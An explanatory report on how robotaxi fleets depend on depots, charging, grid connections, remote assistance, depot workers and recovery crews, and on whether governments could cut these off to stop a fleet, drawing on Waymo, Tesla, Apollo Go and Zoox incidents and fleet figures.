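# How autonomous robot fleets depend on depots, charging, maintenance and remote staff, and whether governments can use this to stop them

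## What a robot fleet needs to keep running

An autonomous robot fleet is a group of machines that move and work without a human driver on board and that one company, the operating company, runs as a single service. The best-documented fleets consist of robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. Delivery robots and drones also work in fleets, and several companies want humanoid robots to do the same. The largest operating company in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

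If a private company owned thousands of robots that could move through a city, would its need for power, people and servers keep it under the government's control?

One view is that a government could stop a robot company by cutting off the supplies its robots need and waiting for them to run down, without having to chase them on the road. A robot's battery runs down in hours, and the robot then has to return to a charger, which occupies land and draws metered electricity in some government's jurisdiction. People clean and repair the robot, and its data travel over mobile networks that the state licenses.

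Cutting off what a fleet needs may not stop it soon enough, since a fleet that can work for a day after losing power can do a lot in that day. Some of what it needs may also be in another country, beyond the reach of the government that wants to stop it, though perhaps within reach of another. And a dependency that exists in 2026 may be gone by 2030, because companies have commercial reasons to remove it. For example, a charger that plugs itself in saves the wage of a worker who would plug robots in. The end point of this trend would be self-maintenance, in which robots charge, clean, inspect and repair robots without human labour.

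### A robotaxi's day

The dependencies are easiest to see by following one car. The day described here is a composite, and companies differ in the details.

A driverless car relies on a depot, a data centre and a phone mast before its first passenger gets in. The depot is a fixed site where staff park, charge, clean, inspect and repair the fleet's vehicles. When a passenger orders a ride on a phone, the order goes to the operating company's servers in the data centre, which pick a car and send it the pick-up point over a mobile network.

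On the road, the automated driving system (the onboard sensors, computers and software) drives the vehicle without a human driver. The car carries its own electricity and computes its own steering and braking, so in principle it could make an ordinary trip with everything outside the car switched off. Robotaxis make many trips a day. The Chinese company WeRide, in *WRD 3.0 Becomes China's First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026), reported more than 17 orders per vehicle per day in the first quarter of 2026, rising to 28 at peak periods. Waymo had about 4,000 cars and more than half a million paid rides a week in the autumn, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles* (2026), which works out at about 18 rides per car per day.

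Around midday the car meets a street that firefighters have closed with hoses. Its automated driving system sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the camera pictures and advises it to wait, turn back or go round on the left. In remote assistance, a distant human gives such advice on request while the vehicle controls its own driving, whereas in remote driving the human works the steering, braking or acceleration directly. Situations like the closed street become more common as a service spreads, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars encountering events they have no set response for.

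Press reports blur remote driving and remote advice. UA.News, relaying the car site InsideEVs, writes of staff who "remotely control" Waymo's cars in difficult situations. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a fleet, because a remotely driven car is useless once the link drops, while a car that only takes advice can carry on until it next gets stuck. Published examples of a remote agent at work are scarce. One comes from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company recalled all its vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) includes a remote worker guiding a stuck robotaxi in its account of that recall.

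If no advice comes, or the car cannot safely continue for some other reason, it enters a minimal risk condition, which means it stops, ideally off the road. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, lost contact with the company's cloud platform in Wuhan. This triggered their minimal-risk routine, and they stopped where they were, on the city's ring roads and other main routes, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article on the hundred days after the failure. It puts the number at 80 to 100 cars, while a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* put it at 100 or more. The Chinese article adds that a draft national standard, finished in June, would require automated driving systems to cope on board when communication is poor or remote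 assistance fails. This is a sensible safety rule, but it would also remove one means of stopping a fleet.

When a robotaxi's battery runs low, it drives back to a depot. Waymo needs depot staff to charge and maintain its vehicles, according to UA.News, and the depot needs a grid connection that can charge many cars at once. Staff also clean the sensors, check the tyres and wipe the seats, since there is no driver on board to notice a spilled drink. If a part has failed, the car has to wait for a technician and a replacement part, which may come from far away. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, builds Waymo's Ojai model. Ojais made up 447 of the 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

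All this takes time, and longer service hours are leaving less of it. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxi network ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September. That left eight hours a night for depot work. Since 11 November, Tesla's Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock. A fleet on that schedule has to rotate its cars through the depot, so that some charge while others drive.

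Our car can also receive new software while it is parked. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their behaviour at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person directs the traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy was a software update, so the cars stayed in service. Updates make the fleet depend on the company's engineers and servers, but only weakly, because a car that misses one keeps driving as it did before.

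The car also needs permission to be on the road, which regulators can withdraw. California did this for Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states as well, where the order had no force, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The physical dependencies matter because they might let governments stop a company that ignores such an order.

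### What makes a dependency a chokepoint

Shutting down a fleet stops it from working, while seizing it gives someone else possession of it but not necessarily the ability to operate it. Police who tow a hundred robotaxis to a pound would probably also need the company's servers and access codes to send them anywhere. Officers could not drive Tesla's Cybercab themselves, because Tesla builds it without a steering wheel or pedals.

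A chokepoint is a dependency that is concentrated, hard to replace and within reach of someone who wants to stop the fleet. Endurance is how long the fleet keeps working after someone cuts off a given dependency. Whether a need is a useful chokepoint depends on four tests.

1. How concentrated is it?
2. How soon does the fleet stop without it?
3. How easily can the company replace it?
4. Whose territory is it in?

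A fleet's concentration depends partly on geography. A fleet that charges at two depots is easier to cut off from power than one that charges at two hundred kerbside posts. More than 1,000 of Waymo's vehicles work in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Together with the vehicles registered in Texas, they make up more than half the fleet. Tesla is moving partly towards more dispersed charging. It has begun inviting selected customers to buy their own Cybercabs, and a car kept in its owner's garage overnight can charge there.

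The second test needs care because a fleet rarely stops all at once. Suppose a full battery lasts twelve hours in service and the cars charge in rotation, so their charge levels are spread evenly between full and empty. If the depots lose power, half of the cars on the road are still driving after six hours and a quarter after nine. A company that expected the cut could charge every car beforehand, park three-quarters of them and send them out in turns. Since a parked car uses little electricity, this quarter-strength service would last about two days. These numbers are illustrative, but with other supplies too, how long a fleet lasts depends on how heavily the company chooses to use it.

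Some dependencies leave no such room. The cars that stopped in Wuhan could run for almost no time without their cloud link. It is unclear how much of the fleet this affected, though. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city, but the reports describe only about a tenth of that number as stranded. It also isn't always obvious in advance which supply failures will stop a fleet. Reuters notes that a power cut in San Francisco at the end of 2025 caused Waymo's cars to stall, although they run on batteries.

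Cutting off something a fleet needs will stop it only if the company takes longer to find a replacement than the fleet can run without one. A fleet that can run for a month without deliveries of spare parts will keep running if the company finds another supplier in two weeks, but not if the search takes a year. Money shortens the search, and the larger companies have it. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026, after raising $16 billion in equity earlier in the year, as Ramirez reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*.

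Where a fleet's dependencies are located determines which government can cut them off. Apollo Go carries passengers in Dubai and is testing in London, according to Baidu (2026), and Waymo has announced services in London and Tokyo. In each of these places the cars and chargers are in the host country, while the headquarters, and possibly some of the servers and remote staff, are abroad. The host government may therefore be able to cut off dependencies whose loss stops a fleet slowly, such as charging, but not those whose loss stops it quickly, such as servers and remote staff. The company's home government may be in the opposite position and able to stop cars in another country.

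A dependency can pass one test and fail another. For example, switching off mobile networks could stop a fleet quickly, but it would also disrupt a city's emergency calls, which use the same masts.

### How large the fleets are

The newest counts vary in reliability. Waymo's figures come from the news site Semafor, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plans; Waymo did not immediately reply to Reuters. The Chinese company Pony.ai gave its count with its third-quarter results, summarised in wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Tesla's count is the number of its vehicles on the Texas register, which may include cars that are not carrying riders and leaves out Tesla's cars in Florida and California. Zoox's count comes from the July recall, and its production capacity is the company's own claim, reported in Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy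 car* (2026).

| Operating company | Robotaxis | Date of count | Stated plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October 2026 | 8,000 by the end of 2026, 20,000 by the end of 2027 | Ramirez |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | end of September 2026 | 3,500 by the end of 2026 | wallstreet-online |
| Tesla (Texas only) | 1,507 | 17 November 2026 | new building near Berlin for up to 1 million Cybercabs a year, from 2029 | Teslarati |
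| WeRide | about 1,300 | 30 April 2026 | 200,000 autonomous vehicles, including robotaxis, with Lenovo over five years | WeRide |
| Zoox | 105 | July 2026 | capacity to build up to 100 a week | Campbell; Engadget |

Apollo Go belongs near the top of any such list, but Baidu's third-quarter results don't include its fleet size. Baidu reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres in three months and a presence in 30 cities by October. If each car covered 200 kilometres a day, that distance would take roughly 1,850 cars. This is a crude estimate that leaves out idle cars. Most of the Wuhan fleet was still parked under covers in July, more than three months after the failure.

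The evidence for Waymo's current size is fairly solid. A June recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), and Potter confirms that the company runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Its plan to reach 8,000 vehicles by the end of December is more doubtful. If the fleet had nearly 4,000 vehicles in June and about 4,000 in October, it hardly grew over the summer, and Waymo would have to add almost 400 a week to meet the plan. Waymo also looks likely to miss its target for rides. In October 2025 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, spoke of one million a week by the end of 2026 (Observer, 2025, *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next*), but by September 2026 the company had reached only a little over half of that.

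Other fleets have grown quickly from a low base. Tesla had 420 vehicles on the Texas register in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and more than three times as many by mid-November. Pony.ai's fleet grew from fewer than 300 robotaxis to 1,446 in about a year, according to its announcement *Pony.ai Targets 3,000 Robotaxis in Over 20 Cities in 2026* (2026), and then nearly doubled in six months.

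Uber, the ride-hailing company, wants 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027 and eventually 120,000, with no date set for the larger number, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). Some of its robotaxi services rely on more than one company. In Atlanta, for example, passengers order Waymo's cars through Uber's app, so the service depends on both firms' systems, and a government could put pressure on either firm.

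The thousands of robots per city in the opening question are still a little way off. The largest single-city figures are a little over 1,000 each, for Waymo in Los Angeles and for Apollo Go in Wuhan before the failure. If Waymo reached 20,000 vehicles and kept a quarter of them in Los Angeles, as it does now, it would have about 5,000 there.

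## Depots, charging and the power grid

Robotaxis usually charge at a small number of fixed depots, whose grid connections a utility can switch off. In theory, this makes charging the most obvious chokepoint.

### What a depot contains

Planning papers show that Tesla wants to convert a warehouse in Irving, a suburb of Dallas, into a large robotaxi depot. *First look at Tesla's Robotaxi depot in Irving, Texas* (Alvarez, 2026) lists 35,000 square feet (about 3,300 square metres) for dispatch, repairs and cleaning, 16 of Tesla's fast chargers and space for up to 212 vehicles, or about one charger for every 13 cars. Cars can share chargers because fast charging takes much less time than driving the battery down, but somebody has to plug the cars in and unplug them all day.

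Depots can also be much smaller. In Santa Monica, a city on the western edge of Los Angeles, Waymo uses two lots next to homes and apartment buildings. Contractors clean and service its 56 cars there while they recharge, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo’s noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026).

Waymo does not own those lots. SMF Property Holdings owns the land and the charging company Voltera runs the site, according to Hall (2026), *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*. Other depots have a similar mix of owners. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft is building an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville for Waymo's cars, according to Axios' *What's next in robotaxis*. The private equity investors EQT and Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to BlackRock, also backed a merger between Voltera and its competitor Revel. The combined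 company has more than 1,000 fast-charging stalls open or under development in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi infrastructure draws investor rush*.

The electricity comes from yet another party. In a paper on its avoided emissions, Waymo lists suppliers including the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power and CleanPowerSF, a San Francisco city programme that delivers power over the wires of a private utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In Arizona, Waymo pays for wind and solar power from plants on a local utility's grid. Through such contracts Waymo chooses which power stations it pays, but its cars still charge from the same local wires as everyone else.

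A government that wants to close a depot can therefore pressure its landlord, charging company or utility, which may have little reason to join the operator in defying the government. Tesla aims to run nearly every layer of its service itself, so governments have fewer outside firms to pressure. Even so, the Irving depot needs a zoning variance from the city.

### Why suitable sites are few

Brett Hauser, then Voltera's chief executive, told Axios that a depot needs between 4 and 12 megawatts of power, and that this much is hard to find in the middle of a city. Voltera had built ten sites at the time, with a total of 40 megawatts, or an average of about 4 megawatts each.

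A robotaxi fleet needs several depots in each city, rather than one huge depot on cheap land outside it. Ming Maa, chief executive of Moove AV, which manages and dispatches Waymo's cars in Phoenix, said that a robotaxi company needs four to six facilities in a "mid-tier market". He said cars that charge near passengers drive fewer empty miles and reach them sooner.

Land near the centre also needs the right zoning and a strong enough grid connection. The utility sizes that connection for every charger running at once, even if this seldom happens. Old factories are attractive because they already have heavy wiring. Revel turned part of a former Pfizer plant in Brooklyn into a charging hub with 25 stalls and 7 megawatts of power, or 280 kilowatts per stall. Frank Reig, who now leads Voltera, told Axios that there are only "a handful of sites in every market", and according to the same article,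 building a city's depots and chargers takes three years or more. Hauser and Reig both sell depots and benefit if depots seem scarce, but the amounts being invested suggest that others believe them. Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots in three cities, and Terawatt Infrastructure, a competitor of Voltera, wants to raise up to $1.5 billion for dozens of charging hubs.

Neighbours further narrow the choice of sites. In September 2026 San Diego's city council passed a resolution asking California to give cities more say over driverless cars. It also asked for charging hubs to be kept away from homes, schools and public safety facilities, according to the L.A. Times' *‘They come in droves’* (2026).

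A depot that takes three years to build would come too late for Waymo's reported plan to reach 20,000 cars, which leaves the company only 14 months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Unless most of the depots for those cars are already under construction, many of the cars will have to charge elsewhere. A company that lost its depots to a government could not build new ones in time either, so it would have to rely on the charge left in its cars and on other people's chargers.

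### How long the cars can drive without charging

A robotaxi uses energy in two ways. Moving the car takes a certain amount per mile. The computers, sensors and climate control also draw power for as long as they are on, whether or not the car is moving. The number of hours a car can keep going, T, is the energy left in its battery divided by the rate at which it uses that energy:

T = sE / (p + ev)

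Here s is the share of charge left; E is the usable energy of a full battery, in kilowatt-hours; p is the power that computers, sensors and climate control draw, in kilowatts; e is the energy needed to drive one mile; and v is the average speed in miles per hour, including stops.

Suppose a car has an 80 kilowatt-hour battery, its onboard systems draw 2.5 kilowatts, and driving takes another 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile at an average of 12 miles per hour. Suppose too that cars go to the depot at 20 per cent charge and leave it full. If their charge levels are spread evenly between those two points, the average car is at 60 per cent, with 48 kilowatt-hours left. It uses 6.1 kilowatts while driving, so it can drive for about 8 hours and cover about 94 miles. If it stands still with its systems on, it lasts about 19 hours.

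These inputs are assumptions, not Waymo's figures, but the company's mileage offers a rough check on the speed. In February 2026 its fleet of 3,000 vehicles was driving over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 190 miles per vehicle per day. At 12 miles per hour a car would need 16 hours to drive that far, leaving 8 hours for charging, cleaning and waiting. At 8 miles per hour it would need about 24 hours, so the true average speed is probably well above 8.

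Two of the inputs for Tesla's Cybercab are public. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has announced a 40-kilowatt-hour battery, and Alvarez quotes Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, as saying that the car uses 0.165 kilowatt-hours per mile. Both figures come from the manufacturer, and consumption in city traffic may well be higher. How much power the Cybercab's computers and climate control draw is still a guess, so the table gives two values.

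| Case | Energy left (kWh) | Onboard systems (kW) | Driving energy (kWh per mile) | Speed (mph) | Endurance (hours) | Distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average car, 60% charge | 48 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 12 | 7.9 | 94 |
| Same car, heavier consumption | 48 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 12 | 6.6 | 79 |
| Same car, faster roads | 48 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 25 | 4.8 | 120 |
| Same car, standing still | 48 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 19.2 | 0 |
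| Full battery | 80 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 12 | 13.1 | 157 |
| Cybercab, 60% charge | 24 | 2.5 | 0.165 | 12 | 5.4 | 64 |
| Cybercab, 60% charge, frugal systems | 24 | 1.0 | 0.165 | 12 | 8.1 | 97 |

The Cybercab's battery is half the size of the larger car's, but it can drive for more than half as long because it needs so little energy per mile. Its onboard systems therefore use a larger share of its energy. If they drew 1 kilowatt instead of 2.5, it would drive for about as long as the larger car.

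A fleet of the larger cars would stop gradually if every depot in a city lost power. If the power failed at noon, the cars at 20 per cent charge would stop at about 2:30 pm, half the fleet would still be driving shortly before 8 pm, and the last cars would run flat at about 1 am. The company could keep some cars running for several days by parking most of the fleet and sending the cars out in turns.

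A company short of electricity could also cut wasted driving. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Much of this is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its passenger. But miles with no ride assigned had risen by half in a single quarter, and a company saving power would cut those first.

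### The flat batteries of July 2026

On the evening of 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the streets of northern San Francisco and trapped dozens of Waymo's cars. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo's staff and the local authorities, mainly the fire department, needed several hours to clear the cars (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed.

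One evening away from its chargers probably would not disable a robotaxi fleet. By the formula, a car that stands in traffic for three hours with its systems on uses 7.5 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of an 80-kilowatt-hour battery. Only cars that were already close to empty should have run flat, and there is no claim in these reports that most of the stranded cars did.

Other cars stopped for different reasons. At one junction, other robotaxis queued behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Many people nearby also lost mobile service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a stuck car can't get help without communications.

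The evening is more useful to a government as a warning about side effects. A few cars with dead batteries made a bad traffic jam worse, and each needed a tow truck that first had to get through the same jam. If a government cut the power to a city's depots and the operating company kept its cars on the road until their batteries ran out, hundreds could stop in traffic in a single night. A company might do this deliberately to make the power cut as disruptive as possible.

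### How much power a fleet draws

Based on the same inputs, a car that drives 190 miles a day uses 57 kilowatt-hours to move and another 40 to run its onboard systems over 16 hours of driving. The total is about 97 kilowatt-hours a day, or 4 kilowatts on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars therefore needs about 4 megawatts, as much as some 3,300 average American homes. Charging losses would add perhaps a tenth.

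At the start of September 2026, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger 2026). Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard. Divided among the cars in these two fleets, that is about 170 miles per car per day, not far below the February figure. All of that driving would have needed about 7.7 megawatts on average, which a single depot at the top of Hauser's range could supply.

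A city's depots probably have far more power than the fleet needs on average. Four sites with 4 megawatts each could deliver 16 megawatts, four times the average demand of 1,000 cars. This estimate is rough because it combines Hauser's figure with Maa's, and some of Maa's four to six facilities may be small. The spare capacity exists because cars charge when few people want rides, and because a company picks its sites partly for their location. With that much to spare, a government that closed one or two depots would do little more than inconvenience the company. The cars would drive further to charge, and more of them would charge at busy times. To stop the fleet, the government would have to close nearly all the depots on the same day.

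### The dispute in Santa Monica

One city, Santa Monica, has tried to close depots at night against the operating company's will. Waymo began using its two lots there around the turn of 2025. The city had approved the charging stations, but until residents complained, its officials did not know that 56 cars would charge there around the clock, according to emails and documents that the L.A. Times obtained. The neighbours objected to reversing beeps, humming, bright lights and workers' voices. Waymo said it had shortened working hours at the site, bought quieter equipment and planted trees, according to CBS News' *Court halts overnight Waymo charging at Santa Monica Broadway lots*.

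In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to order an end to overnight work at the lots. Waymo did not comply and sued the city in December. The city sued back a week later, asking the court to declare the lots a public nuisance. On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips issued a preliminary injunction barring Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. Waymo said it would obey, but it also appealed.

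The injunction held for less than three weeks. In mid-August the California Court of Appeal paused it while considering Waymo's request, and Waymo went back to using the lots around the clock, the Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026) reports. In September the court extended the pause until it decides the appeal, so Waymo may charge its cars there all night until then. The order Hall quotes only suspends the injunction, though he describes it as overturned, and the nuisance case is still heading for trial.

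Santa Monica wanted quiet and said throughout that it was not trying to drive robotaxis out of the city. Still, its case suggests that this method is slow. Eight months passed between the council's order and a court injunction, while a robotaxi can run for only hours without charging. A government acting in an emergency would need powers that take effect before the company can get to a judge.

A night-time closure like this one hardly reduces a fleet's ability to work. Waymo argued that without the lots it could not offer rides in Santa Monica at night, but Judge Phillips found no competent evidence for this, because the company could use cars that had charged during the day. The formula supports his finding, since the closure lasted seven hours and a full battery lasts about thirteen. Waymo had also told the court that night rides were a very small share of its total, so it would have had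 to hold back only a few cars.

### Charging somewhere else

Public chargers are the quickest replacement for a depot. When Waymo opened in San Diego in September 2026, its cars filled so many fast-charging stations that local drivers complained of waiting 30 minutes to an hour, according to the L.A. Times. One resident found three Waymos at a station with four spots. Some of the stations belong to Electrify America, which has 13 in San Diego and more than 300 in California, and says it has no official partnership with Waymo. Others belong to EVgo, which had set aside 120 stalls for autonomous vehicle companies earlier in the year but says its San Diego stations are open to everyone. People have also photographed Waymo's cars at public chargers in Nashville and St. Louis.

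About 67 public charging stalls could supply a fleet of 1,000 cars if each stall delivered 60 kilowatts on average and was never idle. Other drivers use these stalls too, so the fleet would have to spread over several times that number. This would cause long queues and anger the public, but the cars would keep running.

Waymo's cars can't plug themselves in, so the company posts staff at some public stations to do it. A government trying to stop the fleet could order those staff to leave. This weakness may not last, because the charging firm Rocsys is testing a robotic arm for depots, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), and similar machines could one day be used at public stations. A government could also order the charging networks to refuse the fleet's cars. Most would probably obey, because they have ordinary customers and licences to protect. San Diego has no such plan, and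 a city spokesperson said that robotaxis may use its public stations for the same fees as anyone else.

Some use of public charging is also limited to a service's early months. Waymo told the newspaper that it gives priority to dedicated charging and builds its own charging sites as a city's service matures. If it does, its charging will become more concentrated and so easier to cut off.

A company that expected to lose grid power could instead generate or store electricity at the depot. Diesel generators are the most practical choice, and the company could buy or rent enough of them within weeks. A generator produces three to four kilowatt-hours per litre of fuel, so supplying 1,000 cars with the 97 megawatt-hours they need each day would take 24,000 to 32,000 litres, or roughly one full road tanker. The depot would then depend on daily fuel deliveries, which police can stop at the gate.

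Storage batteries run out sooner. One the size of a shipping container holds about 4 megawatt-hours, enough to keep 1,000 cars working for an hour, so a full day would take about 24 of them. Mobile chargers, which are batteries or generators on a lorry or trailer, have the same limits and supply fewer cars. A lorry carrying a one-megawatt-hour battery could supply ten cars for a day before it needed recharging. Solar panels covering the whole roof of a building like the one in Irving could power only about 33 of Waymo's cars in sunny weather.

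Waymo's depots do not seem to have had much backup power at the end of 2025. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that it began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. during the San Francisco blackout that December because its own facilities had lost power. A company that had prepared for a confrontation would presumably have more backup, but large generators and rows of containers are hard to hide. They also need planning permission, which would give an attentive government months of warning.

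### Switching off a depot and not its neighbours

The December blackout also showed that depots share their grid with the neighbourhood. Electricity reaches a district through a feeder, a line that runs from a substation and often serves thousands of customers. If a government could stop a depot only by switching off its feeder, it would also black out homes, shops and perhaps a clinic. It could hardly keep the feeder off for the several days a careful company might keep operating.

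A utility can usually disconnect a depot without blacking out its neighbours, because a large customer has its own transformer and switch. The utility would need to shut off the whole feeder, the line that supplies the depot and its neighbours, only if technicians couldn't reach the switch, for instance because the company kept them out and no police officer went with them. The largest depots may not share a feeder, since 12 megawatts is about as much as one usually carries. Rules like those that San Diego's council wants would reduce the problem further, because a depot on an industrial estate, away from homes and schools, has fewer neighbours who could lose power.

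The objection is stronger when chargers are scattered. A Cybercab in its owner's garage charges through the household meter, so cutting off its power there would also cut off the family's. Doing that to a thousand households at once would be a much harder decision than disconnecting five depots, and the owners could still use public chargers.

Governments can also close a depot by blocking its entrances, without cutting off anyone's electricity. Some Santa Monica residents obstructed Waymo's robotaxis by placing traffic cones in alleys and at the entrances to its lots, or by stopping their own cars in the way until a queue built up. They called this "stacking the Waymos". Waymo asked a court for a restraining order against one of them and did not get it. Police could block a depot more thoroughly with vans. This would trap the cars inside, whereas after a power cut they could still drive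 away on whatever charge they had. Timing would matter a great deal, because a blockade in the small hours, when few people want rides, could trap a large part of the fleet.

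## Technicians, spare parts and vehicle recovery

If police blocked a depot's gates with vans, they would keep out its workers as well as trapping its cars. Robotaxis need some of those workers every day to clean them and plug them in. They need others less often, to change tyres, repair damage and fetch cars that have stopped on the road. How long a fleet could keep running without these workers depends on which of their jobs can be put off.

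### What depot workers do

Moove AV manages Waymo's cars in Phoenix, and its job advertisement *Autonomous Vehicle Cleaner* describes the daily routine. Workers move cars between charging stalls, plug them in and unplug them, and report bad cables. They disinfect cabins between trips and wear protective clothing to clean up vomit and blood. They follow special procedures to clean the cameras and the lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light). No car moves until a worker has marked it ready in the fleet software.

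Mechanics do the less frequent work. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave changing tyres and calibrating sensors as examples of jobs that will still need people (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*). Calibration means finding exactly where each sensor points so that the car's computer can combine their data. If a lidar is one degree out of line, the car will misplace an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres.

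The table estimates how long a car can go without each job if it drives 190 miles a day, the average for Waymo's fleet in February 2026. It assumes that a set of tyres lasts 35,000 miles.

| Job | How often | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in | once or twice a day | hours |
| Cleaning sensors | daily, more often in bad weather | days, if the weather is dry |
| Cleaning the cabin | daily | indefinitely, if the car carries no passengers |
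| Inspection | every few days | weeks, at growing risk |
| New tyres | every six months | weeks |
| New brake pads | every year or more | months |
| Calibration | after a repair or a knock to a sensor | not at all, for the car affected |
| Bodywork repair | after a collision | indefinitely, if the sensors still work |

A company in conflict with a government could drop more of this work than a taxi service can. If its cars carried no passengers, nobody would be sick in them, and the company could tolerate dents and stained seats that would put off taxi customers. The company also made the rule that a car must be marked ready, so it could lower the standard.

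### How many people a fleet needs

The clearest staffing figure comes from Avomo, a contractor in Austin and Atlanta. The trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech (2026) reports that Avomo has more than 200 specialists for about 400 vehicles, or roughly one for every two. The newsletter took these figures from Avomo's description of itself in an announcement of WeRide and Uber's plans for robotaxis in Madrid (WeRide, 2026). Avomo is the only source for the figures, and the announcement does not explain who counts as a specialist.

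If those 200 people work 40 hours a week, each car gets 20 hours of human labour a week, or nearly three hours a day. Spread evenly over the 168 hours in a week, their shifts would put roughly 48 people on duty at any one time, or one for every eight cars.

Each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which draws on an interview with a worker near San Francisco. Flexdrive, a Lyft subsidiary, planned more than 70 full-time hires for its Nashville depot in 2026, AV Fleet Tech reports. Neither source gives the number of cars per depot. At Avomo's ratio, 70 people would look after about 140 cars, and Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 would need about 2,000 depot workers.

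Waymo told the American senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that these workers greatly outnumber the people who help its cars remotely. Its letter is one of several company letters published with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Besides mechanics and cleaners, it lists electricians, security guards and facilities managers among the people who support its cars in each city.

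### Recovering stopped cars

Some stopped cars need someone to go to them. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues call this person a field operator in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025). When remote support fails, the field operator drives the car by hand until its automation can take over again, or removes it if it is defective. In December 2025, after two empty Waymos touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco, Waymo's roadside team drove both back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

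A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a field worker can't get in and drive it. Tesla wrote in its letter to Markey that its remote staff may, as a last resort, drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour, partly to avoid waiting for a field worker. If the remote link or the car's motor has failed, somebody has to tow the Cybercab.

Small faults can also require a visit. Jacobs explains in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that a Waymo won't move if a sensor detects a partly latched door. Waymo has paid people through a towing app called Honk to shut such doors. Finding the car can take them up to an hour, according to Fortune (2026).

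Recovery is slow when many cars stop together. Ten crews that each need an hour per car would take ten hours to clear a hundred cars. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, crews had to retrieve at least 63 Waymos by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In the July gridlock, one driver idled for close to two hours before crews hauled away the robotaxis blocking the road, EVwire reports. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) cites records showing that incidents involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lasted from minutes to hours.

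Meanwhile, other robotaxis may queue behind a stopped one, as some did in July. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and that the rest "turn into paperweights" if the first doesn't know what to do (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

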